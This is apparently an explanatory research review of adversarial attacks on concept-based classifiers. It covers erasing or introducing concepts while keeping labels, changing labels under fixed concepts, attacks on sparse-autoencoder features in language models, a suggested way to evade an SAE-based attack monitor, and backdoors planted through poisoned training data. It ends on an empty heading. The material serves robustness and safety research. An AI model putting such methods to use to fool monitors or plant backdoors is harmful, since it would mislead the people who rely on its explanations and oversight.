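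The results establish that the activations with the most influence on a class make better targets than a layer's activations taken indiscriminately, and that some of the damage carries over to other networks. Concept units could still be part of the explanation, since Xu and colleagues found that the units most sensitive to an attack tend to match concepts better than others. An experimenter could test this by labeling the units of the attacked layer with network dissection and running NAA twice, once on the units that match concepts and once on an equal number of unmatched units with the same total attribution. If the first attack transferred better at the same budget, matching a concept would contribute to transfer beyond the units' importance to the class.

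## Can an attacker change the concepts and keep the label, or change the label and keep the concepts?

An attacker can do either, at least against classifiers that report named concepts along with a label. In the ski resort example, researchers had to search for the snow unit after training. The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* instead choose the concepts before training, give each one its own unit in a late layer, and train that unit on images labelled for the concept. The model then computes the class from those units alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) traces the design to Koh and colleagues, who showed in 2020 how to convert an ordinary image classifier into such a model. People can read the concepts as the reasons for the label, and if they correct a wrong concept, the model recomputes the class.

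In symbols, the model is $f(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, turns the image $x$ into one score per concept, between 0 and 1, and the second part, $f$, turns the scores into a class. A score of at least 0.5 usually counts as "present". Suppose a small model tells crows from gulls by three concepts, and "crow" leads "gull" by

$$2(\text{black wings}) + 1(\text{thick beak}) - 2(\text{pale legs}) - 1$$

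| | Black wings | Thick beak | Pale legs | Lead of "crow" | Concepts listed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 | black wings, thick beak | crow |
| Concept erased | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | thick beak | crow |
| Label changed | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.25 | black wings, thick beak | gull |

When the attacker erases "black wings", the model still predicts "crow" from the remaining evidence. When the attacker changes the label to "gull", all three concept scores move toward 0.5 but none crosses it, so the model predicts "gull" with the same traits it had listed for the crow.

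### Changing the concepts while the label stays

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, searched for small pixel changes that rewrite the list of concepts and leave the class alone. Let $R$ be the targeted concepts that the model lists for the original image, $N$ the targeted concepts that it doesn't list, and $\tau$ the threshold. The general attack is

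$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{j \in R} \mathbf{1}\left[g_j(x+\delta) < \tau\right] + \sum_{j \in N} \mathbf{1}\left[g_j(x+\delta) \ge \tau\right]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \arg\max f(g(x+\delta)) = \arg\max f(g(x))$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Erasure* uses only the first sum and removes concepts from the list. *Introduction* uses only the second and adds concepts that don't belong there. *Confounding* uses both. The attack is a form of suppression and promotion in which the label is a constraint instead of the goal. A count of crossed thresholds gives no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a score crosses, so in practice the attack follows a loss that balances the concept scores against the prediction.

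Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each of three datasets. ConceptMNIST contains handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten of which indicate which digit the picture shows. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. OAI contains knee X-rays graded for arthritis severity, with ten medical concepts, such as the spacing between the bones. The team skipped images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted badly, so the attacks started from concept predictions that were at least mostly right.

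They also compared ways of training. *Joint training* trains the concept part and the class part together. *Sequential training* trains the concept part first, then keeps it fixed while training the class part. Their own two-stage schedule trains only the concept part for the first half of training and the whole model for the second. The last two rows of the table add their defence, Robust Concept Learning. Confounding results are given as the overlap (IoU) between the concept lists before and after the attack.

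| Training and attack | Erasure: targeted concepts flipped (ConceptMNIST / CUB / OAI) | Introduction: new concepts, relative to the original number (ConceptMNIST / CUB) | Confounding: overlap of lists (ConceptMNIST / CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary attack | 4% / 1% / 0% | 53% / 8% | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| Joint | 67% / 66% / 62% | 114% / 33% | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% / 56% / 54% | 71% / 30% | 0.44 / 0.23 |
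| Two-stage | 51% / 59% / 54% | 102% / 31% | 0.41 / 0.25 |
| Joint, with defence | 22% / 32% / 5% | 18% / 13% | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Two-stage, with defence | 18% / 23% / 1% | 13% / 23% | 0.55 / 0.54 |

An overlap of 0.20 is a large change. If the model listed 30 concepts for a bird before the attack and 30 after it, only 10 would be the same, yet the species label would not have changed. The 114% for digits may represent only one or two added concepts per image, because a digit can have at most three of the 12 concepts.

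The ordinary attack ignored the concept scores, so its erasure rates are a weak baseline. They probably also understate how much such an attack disturbs concepts, because the same attack kept only 77% of the original concepts in the introduction experiment on birds and left an overlap of 0.51 in the confounding experiment. A concept attack clearly does more damage to the concept list, but the gap between 66% and 1% exaggerates the difference.

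The X-ray concepts take continuous values, so a concept counts as "flipped" when its value changes by more than 2, a shift Sinha and colleagues consider large enough to alter a diagnosis. In their example, the score for bone spurs on the femur rises sharply while the severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusted the concepts might then prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

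An attacker can change the concepts and keep the label because many combinations of concept values produce the same label. If the last step is linear and turns ten concept values into one number, the values can move in nine independent directions without changing that number. With many classes, fewer directions leave every score unchanged. But the attacker only needs to keep the same class scoring highest, so the scores can change too if that class has any lead.

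Joint training produced the most erasures on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to spurious links between concepts and classes, which form when the class part of the model influences how it learns the concepts. Sequential training avoids that influence but makes classification somewhat less accurate. The explanation is plausible, but joint training did not do worse than sequential training in every attack. In the confounding attack on X-rays, concepts moved by an average of 1.06 after sequential training and 0.57 after joint training.

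### Training the concept units against attack

Robust Concept Learning is adversarial training with the concept loss in place of the classification loss. PGD alters each training image to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible. The model then learns from a weighted sum of the class and concept losses on the original image and the concept loss on the altered one. Sinha and colleagues argue that ordinary training sets leave gaps an attacker can exploit. Black-winged birds, for example, come in more combinations of size and shape than any dataset covers, and the altered images fill some of those gaps.

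With the two-stage schedule, the defence cut erasure to 18%, 23% and 1%. It helped less against confounding. The overlap of 0.54 on the CUB bird dataset means that about 21 of 30 concepts survived, so the attacker could still replace nearly a third of the list. Against introduction on CUB, the defence worked better with joint training than with the two-stage schedule.

On the X-rays, the confounding attack moved the defended two-stage model's concepts by an average of 0.0019, about a hundredth of the 0.21 that the ordinary attack caused in an undefended model. The model may have become that stable, or the defence may have left the attack without useful gradients even though harmful images still exist. A search that doesn't rely on gradients would help to tell which explanation is right.

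### Changing the label while the concepts stay

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, tried the opposite, producing a wrong class while leaving the list of concepts unchanged. Their attack runs ordinary PGD on the classification loss, but before each step it checks for concepts close to their thresholds. For each of these, it finds the pixels whose planned change would push the concept closer to its threshold, and it cancels or partly reverses that change. The attack succeeds when the class changes and fails as soon as any concept crosses its threshold.

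They ran it on a plain concept bottleneck model, using every test image that the model had classified correctly. The success rates count only images where the label changed and no concept did:

| Dataset | Concept-preserving attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

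The result for birds is weaker evidence against concept bottlenecks than it seems, because the model had hardly learned the concepts. For about half of the test images, it got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. For those images, the attack preserved concept predictions that were already unreliable.

ConceptShapes is the better test, because the model did learn its concepts. Opsahl and Antun generated the images, each of which contains two shapes, and the class is the pair, such as "triangle-rectangle". On this dataset, the attack beat PGD, which ignores the concepts, by only four percentage points. PGD still changed the label without changing the concepts in 22.5% to 31.4% of cases.

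The design of ConceptShapes may make this easier. Its concepts describe size, colour, outlines and stripes. None of them names a shape, though certain colours or stripes tend to appear with certain pairs. A model that must recognise a triangle through such concepts can classify better if it encodes information about shapes in the exact values of the scores. Sinha and Zhang call it *concept leakage* when scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

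The number and size of the steps limited the attack, because the pixel budget was so loose that it barely mattered. On CUB, 300 steps of 0.000075 could change an input value by at most 0.0225, or less than 6/255 on the usual scale. On ConceptShapes, 800 steps of 0.001 allowed a change of up to 0.8. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so the actual changes can be smaller. Opsahl and Antun describe the altered images as identical in appearance to the originals, but the step limits by themselves guarantee this only for the CUB bird images.

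### When a bottleneck permits this

Under a strict bottleneck, the class depends on nothing except the concept scores. The label can therefore change under a fixed list only if the scores shift without crossing their thresholds. For two classes and a linear last step, the condition is simple. Let $w_j$ be the weight of concept $j$ in the correct class's lead, and let $m_j$ be how far its score can move in the harmful direction before it reaches the threshold, 0 or 1. Some set of scores with the same list gives the other label if

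$$\text{lead} < \sum_j |w_j|\, m_j$$

For the crow, the right-hand side is $2(0.4) + 1(0.3) + 2(0.3) = 1.7$, which is more than the lead of 1.2. The attacker still has to find pixels that move the scores this way, but a long list of concepts offers little protection by itself, because many small shifts add up, just as they do across pixels. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports that for a bird classifier with 312 concepts, a shift with a total length of 0.46 is typically enough to change the class. A shift of that length is too short to move any score from 0 or 1 across a threshold of 0.5.

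Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the class prevents this attack completely, because the same list of concepts then always gives the same label. Opsahl and Antun tried such a *hard bottleneck* on CUB to see its effect on accuracy, not as a defence, and the plain model became substantially less accurate. This is further evidence that the model had relied on the exact scores and not only on which concepts were present.

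Some architectures let information reach the class prediction without passing through the concepts. In one version of Opsahl and Antun's *hybrid concept-based models*, a connection skips the concept layer and feeds the class layer directly. In another, the class layer receives the last hidden layer along with the concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe similar designs, including a "side channel" that predicts the class from both the image and the concepts. Designers added these routes partly to reduce leakage, since extra information that has its own route is less likely to end up in the concept scores.

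An attacker could use the same route. If the lead is $w \cdot c + v \cdot r$, where $c$ holds the concepts and $r$ the information that bypasses them, changing $r$ alone can change the label, and rounding $c$ doesn't prevent this. Opsahl and Antun did not run their attack on the hybrid models, so how often it would succeed there is unknown. But their accuracy tests suggest that the label can depend heavily on the bypass. Rounding the concepts barely affected the hybrids' accuracy, and on pictures whose concepts had no relation to the class, the hybrids did no worse than a network without concepts.

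### Zero-shot classifiers

*Zero-shot* classifiers also use concepts to classify images, but they can recognize classes absent from their training images. Experts describe each class by a list of concept values. A zebra, for example, is horse-like and striped. The classifier predicts these values for an image and chooses the class whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the prediction. In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), Peng, Ye and colleagues attacked three such classifiers on images of animals, birds and scenes.

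Peng and colleagues' *non-class-preserving concept attack* pushes the predicted concepts as far as possible from their original values, whether or not the label changes. The *class-preserving* version must do so without changing the label. They measured the mean squared error between the predicted concepts and the experts' values, in units of 0.01. For ReZSL, a classifier built on a ResNet, the error on unseen animal classes was 1.60 before any attack. It rose to 4.41 after ten steps of the unconstrained attack. With the label held fixed, it rose only to 2.20 after five steps and 2.21 after ten.

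The attack therefore lost most of its effect when it had to keep the label. Across the three classifiers and three datasets, the constrained attack added about 14% to 44% as much error on unseen classes as the unconstrained one. Peng and colleagues attribute the plateau to the constraint, since the concepts can change only so far before another class becomes the best match. One search could have missed a worse image, but the result makes it unlikely that concepts and labels are independent.

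This result is consistent with the high erasure rates in bottleneck models because the two experiments measure different things. A score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete erasure but adds almost nothing to a squared error. An attacker can therefore change much of a yes-or-no list of concepts while changing the underlying scores only moderately. A user who sees only the scores may miss a change that would look large in the list.

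The zero-shot experiments also include a case where the label fails more completely than the concepts. When both familiar and new classes are possible answers, these classifiers favour the familiar ones, so engineers subtract a constant from the familiar classes' scores. Five steps of PGD on the label reduced ReZSL's accuracy on familiar animals from 84.8% to 0%, while accuracy on new ones was 37.5%. When Peng and colleagues chose a new constant for the attacked images, accuracy recovered to 35.9% on familiar classes and was 31.5% on new ones. The attacked concept values still contained enough information to identify about a third of the animals, and part of the failure came from using a constant that no longer suited those values.

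This isn't a defence, because the experimenters chose the new constant by testing it on the attacked images. The effect also disappears under an attack designed to prevent it. When Peng and colleagues directly widened the gap between the scores of familiar and new classes, even the best constant gave only 3.2% and 5.9%.

### Sparse features under attack

A concept bottleneck model predicts the label from its concept units. A sparse autoencoder instead extracts features from a model's activations, and the model does not use those features to predict the label. An attacker may therefore be able to change the features with little change to the model's own computation.

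Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in language models. They used a gradient-guided search to choose a single token, the unit of text a language model reads, to replace or add in inputs of roughly 5 to 30 tokens. In their main experiment, they could switch on or off more than 60% of the features they selected, and about 90% when the aim was only to switch them off. Changing or adding one token could also reduce the overlap between the most active features before and after the attack to 20–30%.

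They then trained linear probes on the language model's activations to detect four broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The model had therefore kept the broad concept while the autoencoder produced a largely different set of features. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probes tested for general topics, while the features are often much more specific. A specific feature could correctly change if the new token altered the meaning of a short sentence, and no change to text is invisible in the way a small pixel change can be. Replacing a word with a synonym, which should preserve the meaning, still changed about 30% of the most active features, though it never switched any of the individually selected ones.

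For images, the evidence is more preliminary and concerns attacks on the label. In an exploratory experiment, Stevinson and colleagues made 10,000 successful adversarial images for a CLIP vision transformer, with an L∞ budget of 0.02. They then replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and let the model continue. If the sparse features had recorded only what the picture showed, the correct label should have returned. It seldom did:

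| Layer replaced by its reconstruction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 2 | 99% | 2% |
| Layer 5 | 99% | 1% |
| Layer 8 | 99% | 1% |
| Layer 11 | 86% | 11% |

Most of the attack's effect therefore passes through the features. The small recovery at layer 11 came with a larger loss on clean images. In language models, by contrast, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting an autoencoder weakens attacks made on the original model, and that sparser autoencoders weaken them more. Those attacks add text, so the difference may be due to the kind of attack as much as to the autoencoder.

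If attacks leave traces in sparse features, a monitor can check for them. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes such a monitor for models that process both images and text. It ranks features by how much more strongly they respond to attacked images than to clean ones, and tracks the highest-ranked ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who knows which features are tracked could evade the monitor by adding a constraint that keeps their activations low, much as Sinha and colleagues' attack keeps the label fixed.

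### Checking the label against the concepts

A doctor who sees the expected grade on an attacked X-ray can't infer that the concepts behind it are intact, and a plausible list of concepts doesn't confirm the grade. Correcting wrong concepts by hand can repair some errors, but it doesn't help when an attack has changed the label and left the concepts unchanged, because there are no wrong concepts to correct.

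Comparing the predicted concepts with the predicted label would expose some attacks. In the usual version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, because researchers merged the annotators' answers by majority vote. A defender can therefore check the model's concepts against the standard list for the species it predicts. This would catch an image labeled as a crow with a third of a crow's traits, or one labeled as a gull with a crow's traits. But it would also raise many false alarms if the model gets 15 concepts wrong on half of its clean images. For knee X-rays, patients with the same grade can have different concepts, so a mismatch is harder to define. Sinha and colleagues similarly point out that erasure is hardest to detect when images of one class legitimately differ in their concepts.

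The check also fails when an attacker changes the concepts and the label consistently. If the attack pushes the crow's concepts across their thresholds until they match a gull's, the concept list and the label agree, but both are wrong.

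## Are classifiers that decide through named concepts harder to fool?

Concept bottleneck models are not generally harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. In matched tests, they do better against some changes and worse against others. The largest published gain in robustness is based on a distance that no working classifier could have.

Deciding through named concepts could make a classifier either harder or easier to fool. A bottleneck with 15 concepts passes on 15 numbers per image, while the layer before it may have 2,048. Many changes to that earlier layer never affect the label, so the bottleneck might act as a filter. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, found that bottleneck models, particularly sequentially trained ones, withstood adversarial attacks better than standard convolutional networks.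 But the bottleneck might also leave an attacker with only a few values to target. Sinha and colleagues could erase most of the concepts they targeted without changing the label, and if concepts are that easy to change, the label may be too.

The argument that the bottleneck filters out perturbations works best for random noise, which spreads over all 2,048 directions, so the bottleneck removes most of it. An attacker who can read gradients puts the whole perturbation into the few directions that get through. Robustness to this attack depends on how easily pixel changes can shift activations along those directions, not on how many other directions the bottleneck discards.

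### A matched comparison

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck, which freezes a trained ResNet-50 and reads concepts from its activations along concept directions. They used the CUB bird dataset with 15 concepts and RIVAL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles labelled with 18 attributes.

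They did not alter photographs directly. Instead, an image generator turned a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture, passing through a layer of named concepts on the way. A *geometric* change adds noise to the latent code. A *semantic* change switches some of the generator's concepts from present to absent or the reverse. The generator then draws a new picture and both classifiers label it. The team used only pictures that both classifiers had originally labelled alike, and counted how often each one changed its answer. On CUB, the results were:

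| Change to the generator | Standard ResNet-50: labels changed | Concept bottleneck: labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise of 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck changed its label slightly more often at every strength, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five switched concepts remained significant. On RIVAL-10, both classifiers kept their labels on about 94% of pictures even with ten of the 18 concepts switched, and their rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

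Such small gaps are not surprising. Both models use the same fixed activations, and if the bottleneck's class layer is linear, as is usual, both compute class scores as a linear function of those activations. The bottleneck is then a second linear classifier on the same features, restricted to combinations of its concept directions. This restriction may be slight for RIVAL-10, because a choice among ten classes depends on only nine independent differences between scores, and the bottleneck has 18 concepts to express them.

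A changed label isn't always an error. If the generator turns a bird's black wings white and shortens its beak, the new picture may show another species, and a classifier that changes its answer may be right. The table therefore shows how stable the labels are, which is only partly a measure of robustness. The percentages also aren't comparable with PGD success rates, because the generator has no limit on how much it can change the pixels.

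### Searching for the worst change

Random changes can miss a weakness that a search would find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, through the generator and the classifier together. The attacker could change either the latent code or the generator's concepts by a limited amount. The figures give the share of CUB pictures on which each classifier kept its label:

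| What the attacker changed | Budget | Standard ResNet-50 | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck did better against attacks on the latent code and worse against attacks on the concepts, which gives some support to both expectations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which the bottleneck filters geometric changes but gives the attacker a new way in. The experiment does not show that it gives a new way in, because the attacker altered the generator's concepts, not the classifier's concept layer. That is why the same attack could run against a standard ResNet-50, which has no such layer. The bottleneck seems to be more sensitive to pictures whose concepts have changed, which is partly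 what its designers wanted from a model that decides by concepts.

The first half is also uncertain. The bottleneck was slightly less stable under random latent noise but clearly more stable under a gradient search. It may have fewer nearby directions that destabilize it, or its gradients may guide the search less well.

The team also computed guarantees with *randomised smoothing*, which labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. With latent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if the winning class has a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, no change to the latent code shorter than

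$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.13. On CUB at that noise level, the guaranteed radius averaged 0.103 for the standard model and 0.092 for the bottleneck, and the standard model was also right more often, by 81.7% to 77.2%.

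A similar calculation for switched concepts gave an average guarantee of at most 0.009 concepts on CUB for either model, so fewer than one in a hundred correctly labelled pictures had a guarantee against even a single switch. On RIVAL-10, the average reached about three concepts for both models.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when classes resemble one another. This may hold for some networks, but the results don't support it as a general rule. When they added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, latent noise of 0.5 changed the bottleneck's label on 7.4% of pictures and the standard ResNet-50's on 9.9%. With DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, the figures were 12.2% for the bottleneck and 9.1% for the standard model. On CUB, where all the classes are birds, the standard model was also more stable under random changes.

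### Blur, fog and missing pixels

If a bottleneck filters random noise, it should help with ordinary damage to images. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three bottleneck models on pictures with ten kinds of damage, including blur, fog, sensor noise and missing pixels. All three models read the same fixed CLIP features, and so did a linear classifier that the team trained directly on them, without concepts. The damaged figures are averages at the middle of five levels of severity:

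| Classifier on CLIP features | ImageNet: clean / damaged | CUB: clean / damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct linear classifier | 79.7% / 56.7% | 81.4% / 59.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5% / 53.2% | 75.1% / 39.7% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0% / 49.7% | 77.7% / 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% / 45.1% | 75.8% / 35.1% |

The label-free and post-hoc models take their concepts from lists of words, while DCBM groups pieces cut from training photographs into visual concepts. On ImageNet, the direct classifier lost 23.0 points under damage and the bottlenecks lost between 22.3 and 24.7, so the concepts made little difference. On CUB, the direct classifier lost 22.3 points and the bottlenecks lost between 26.9 and 40.7. These results show no sign that the concept layer filters out damage, and on CUB it seems to have made the loss larger.

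The concept layer in DCBM can amplify a disturbance. The model passes 2,048 nearly equal concept scores through a softmax, so each resulting activation typically varies by only a few hundred-thousandths from image to image. It then divides each activation by its usual variation before computing the class. In a cockatoo photograph with missing pixels, the leading concept's activation fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After the division, the fall was from 4.4 to 1.6, and the label changed to "American egret". At the most severe level of disturbance, the leading concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures on average, depending on the model, although the CLIP features still pointed in a broadly similar direction.

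Choosing concepts for stability helped. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how far each concept moved when pictures were damaged, removed the concepts that moved most and retrained the class layer. Accuracy on damaged pictures rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random never helped. Every pruned model was still less accurate than the direct classifier. The tests did not include a search for worst-case changes, so a concept that is stable under fog may still be easy for an attacker to move.

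### The smallest change in concepts that flips a label

Another approach measures robustness inside the concept layer, by how far the concept scores must move before the label changes. Sridhar uses the fact that this distance has a simple formula when the class layer is linear. Let $c$ be the vector of concept scores and let class $k$ receive the score $w_k \cdot c + b_k$. The correct class $y$ then leads class $t$ by

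$$m_t = (w_y - w_t)\cdot c + b_y - b_t$$

A change $d$ to the concept scores alters this lead by $(w_y - w_t)\cdot d$. As with the three hidden units for snow, mountain and bed, the shortest change that removes the lead points directly against the weights, which here are the differences between two classes' weights:

$$d = -\frac{m_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|^2}\,(w_y - w_t), \qquad \|d\| = \frac{m_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

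The label flips as soon as any class overtakes the correct one, so the distance for the image is the smallest of these lengths:

$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{m_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

The photograph of a crow scored 0.90 for black wings, 0.80 for a thick beak and 0.20 for pale legs, and "crow" led "gull" by 1.2. The three concepts have weights of 2, 1 and −2 in that lead. The weight vector has length 3, so the scores are 1.2/3 = 0.4 away from the nearest tie between the two classes. The smallest change that produces a tie moves the scores to about 0.63, 0.67 and 0.47. None of them crosses 0.5, so in this case the smallest change that flips the label also leaves the same concepts marked as present.

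The formula has a practical advantage over distances between ordinary hidden activations because concept scores always lie between 0 and 1, so a network can't appear more robust merely by making its scores larger. Multiplying all the class weights and constants by ten doesn't change the distance either, because the lead and the length of the weight difference both grow tenfold. The formula doesn't account for the limits at 0 and 1, so if the shortest change would take a score outside them, the real distance is longer.

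Sridhar applied the measure to 15 of CUB's 200 species. The model was a ResNet-18 followed by a linear layer that predicted 312 concepts and a second linear layer that predicted the species from those concepts. Without any defence, the model was 72.2% accurate and the reported distance was 0.46. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 312 concepts, moves each score by only 0.026.

### Does SPECTRA make the concepts harder to attack?

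Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, rewards the model during training for a large distance. It adds the term

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 + \rho^2\right)$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes $\rho$ up. According to Sridhar, the defence raises the distance from 0.46 to more than 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original. Those two achievements belong to different models:

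| Strength $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The model with a distance above 4,200 lost more than ten points of accuracy. The model with a distance of 14.3 lost little, and Sridhar recommends that setting.

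The larger distances can't be right, because two vectors of 312 concept scores, each between 0 and 1, can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. Suppose the model labels one image a crow and another a gull. Replacing the first image's concept scores with the second's changes the label, so the distance from the first image to the nearest other class is at most 17.7. The same limit holds for every image, and therefore for any average over images, as long as the model gives at least two different answers. It must do so, because its accuracy is 61.6%, and a model that always gave the same answer would be right only about one time in 15.

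Even an average distance of 14.3 looks too large. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so a model that is right on 70.2% of images from 15 species must assign at least 11 different labels. One image from each of 11 labels makes 55 pairs. A single concept can separate at most 30 of those pairs, which happens when it is 1 for five of the images and 0 for the other six. Over 312 concepts, the average squared distance between pairs is therefore at most $312 \times 30/55 \approx 170$, or a distance of about 13. An image's distance to the nearest other class can't exceed its distance to any image with another label, so with the labels weighted equally, the average should be no more than about 13.

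The impossible values may come from a second formula, whose result Sridhar's algorithm returns by default. This formula looks for a change that makes the target class lead every other class by exactly the same tiny amount, which is a much stricter requirement than changing the label. When the classes' weights are nearly dependent on one another, meeting it can take an enormous change, even if a small one would flip the label. In that case, the defence may have made the stricter requirement harder to meet without moving the nearest boundary very far.

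SPECTRA also doesn't directly train the concept predictor to resist an attacker's changes to the pixels. In the published algorithm, the extra term measures distance from the annotators' concept labels, not from the concepts the network predicts, so it acts directly only on the class layer. Sridhar shows two photographs on which PGD or random noise changed the undefended model's prediction but not the defended model's. Two examples can't establish a success rate, and the table contains no test with a pixel budget.

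### From concepts back to pixels

Sridhar argues that a defence of the concept layer also protects the input, because harder concept changes must require larger pixel changes. The argument starts from a sound inequality. Let $h$ be the function that turns pixels into concept scores, and suppose that a pixel change of length 1 never moves the scores by more than $L$. Mathematicians call such a function *L-Lipschitz*. Any pixel change that produces the concept change $\delta_c$ must then satisfy

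$$\|\delta_x\| \ge \frac{\|\delta_c\|}{L}$$

This minimum rises if the concepts have to move further, but an attack may need far more than the minimum for some concepts and only slightly more for others.

Sridhar goes further with a theorem about pairs of concept changes. If one change is longer than another, the theorem states, the smallest pixel change that produces it must also be longer, by at least the difference in concept length divided by $L$. The only extra condition is that $h$ be locally invertible. A case with two pixels and two concepts refutes this:

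$$h(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\; 0.1\,x_2)$$

This function is invertible and has $L = 1$. To move the second concept by 0.5, an attacker must change the second pixel by 5. To move the first concept by 1, the attacker must change the first pixel by only 1. The larger concept change therefore needs one-fifth the pixel change, although according to the theorem it should need a pixel change at least 0.5 larger. The original inequality still holds, because $5 > 0.5$ and $1 \geq 1$.

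A defence can increase the distance an attacker must cover in concept space and still make the classifier easier to fool. For example, a classifier's label might depend on the second concept and flip when that concept moves by 0.5. If a defender retrains the classifier so that the label depends on the first concept and flips only when that concept moves by 1, the distance in concept space doubles, but the pixel change an attacker needs falls from 5 to 1.

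A better measure takes the pixels into account from the start. For small changes, let $J$ be the matrix that lists how strongly each concept responds to each pixel. The shortest pixel change that closes the lead over class $t$ then has a length of about

$$\frac{m_t}{\|J^{\top}(w_y - w_t)\|}$$

A defender can raise this number by enlarging the lead or by making the important concepts less sensitive to pixel changes. SPECTRA's extra term contains no $J$, so it does not directly target that sensitivity. Sinha and colleagues' adversarial training does, because it trains the concept predictor on altered images, though it aims to protect the concept list rather than the label.

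### Attackers who can alter the model

An attacker who can change the model or its training data can plant a weakness in the concept layer instead of having to find one. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) studies this threat in *prototype networks*, another design intended to be interpretable. These networks classify an image by how similar its parts are to stored patches from training photographs, called prototypes, rather than by named concepts. Prototype networks aren't obviously more stable than ordinary ones. In the generator tests run by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a prototype network called PixPNet changed its label more often than a standard ResNet-50 in all four settings they report.

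Baniecki and Biecek took ProtoViT, a prototype network that identifies bird species in the CUB dataset, and replaced its bird prototypes with the best-matching patches from photographs of cars. After further training, the best version identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the replacement. The smallest version fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one photograph, the network's most important evidence for the species was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight. High accuracy therefore doesn't confirm that a network's interpretable parts mean what they appear to mean.

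Baniecki and Biecek also planted *backdoors*, which make a model behave normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. In a network that classifies skin lesions, small patches in a corner of the picture changed the diagnosis in 91.0% of cases, while the network's explanation tended to stay close to the original. The network lost almost no accuracy on clean pictures. They expect concept bottlenecks to be safer, because labelled concepts specify what each unit should detect and make a strange explanation easier to notice, but they did not test this.

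In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in concept bottlenecks by changing the concept and class labels of some training examples, so that a pattern in 20 of 116 bird concepts would produce a class of their choice. With 10% of the examples altered, the pattern worked 93.0% of the time, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 80.7% to 75.5%. In that test they wrote the pattern straight into the concept scores, which is activation editing. In the 2026 version of the paper, the success rate was 53.29% when the trigger had to come from a change to the picture. Both attacks require control of part of the training data, so neither rate measures how easily an outsider could fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

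## What happens when the attacker changes concepts that people can see?

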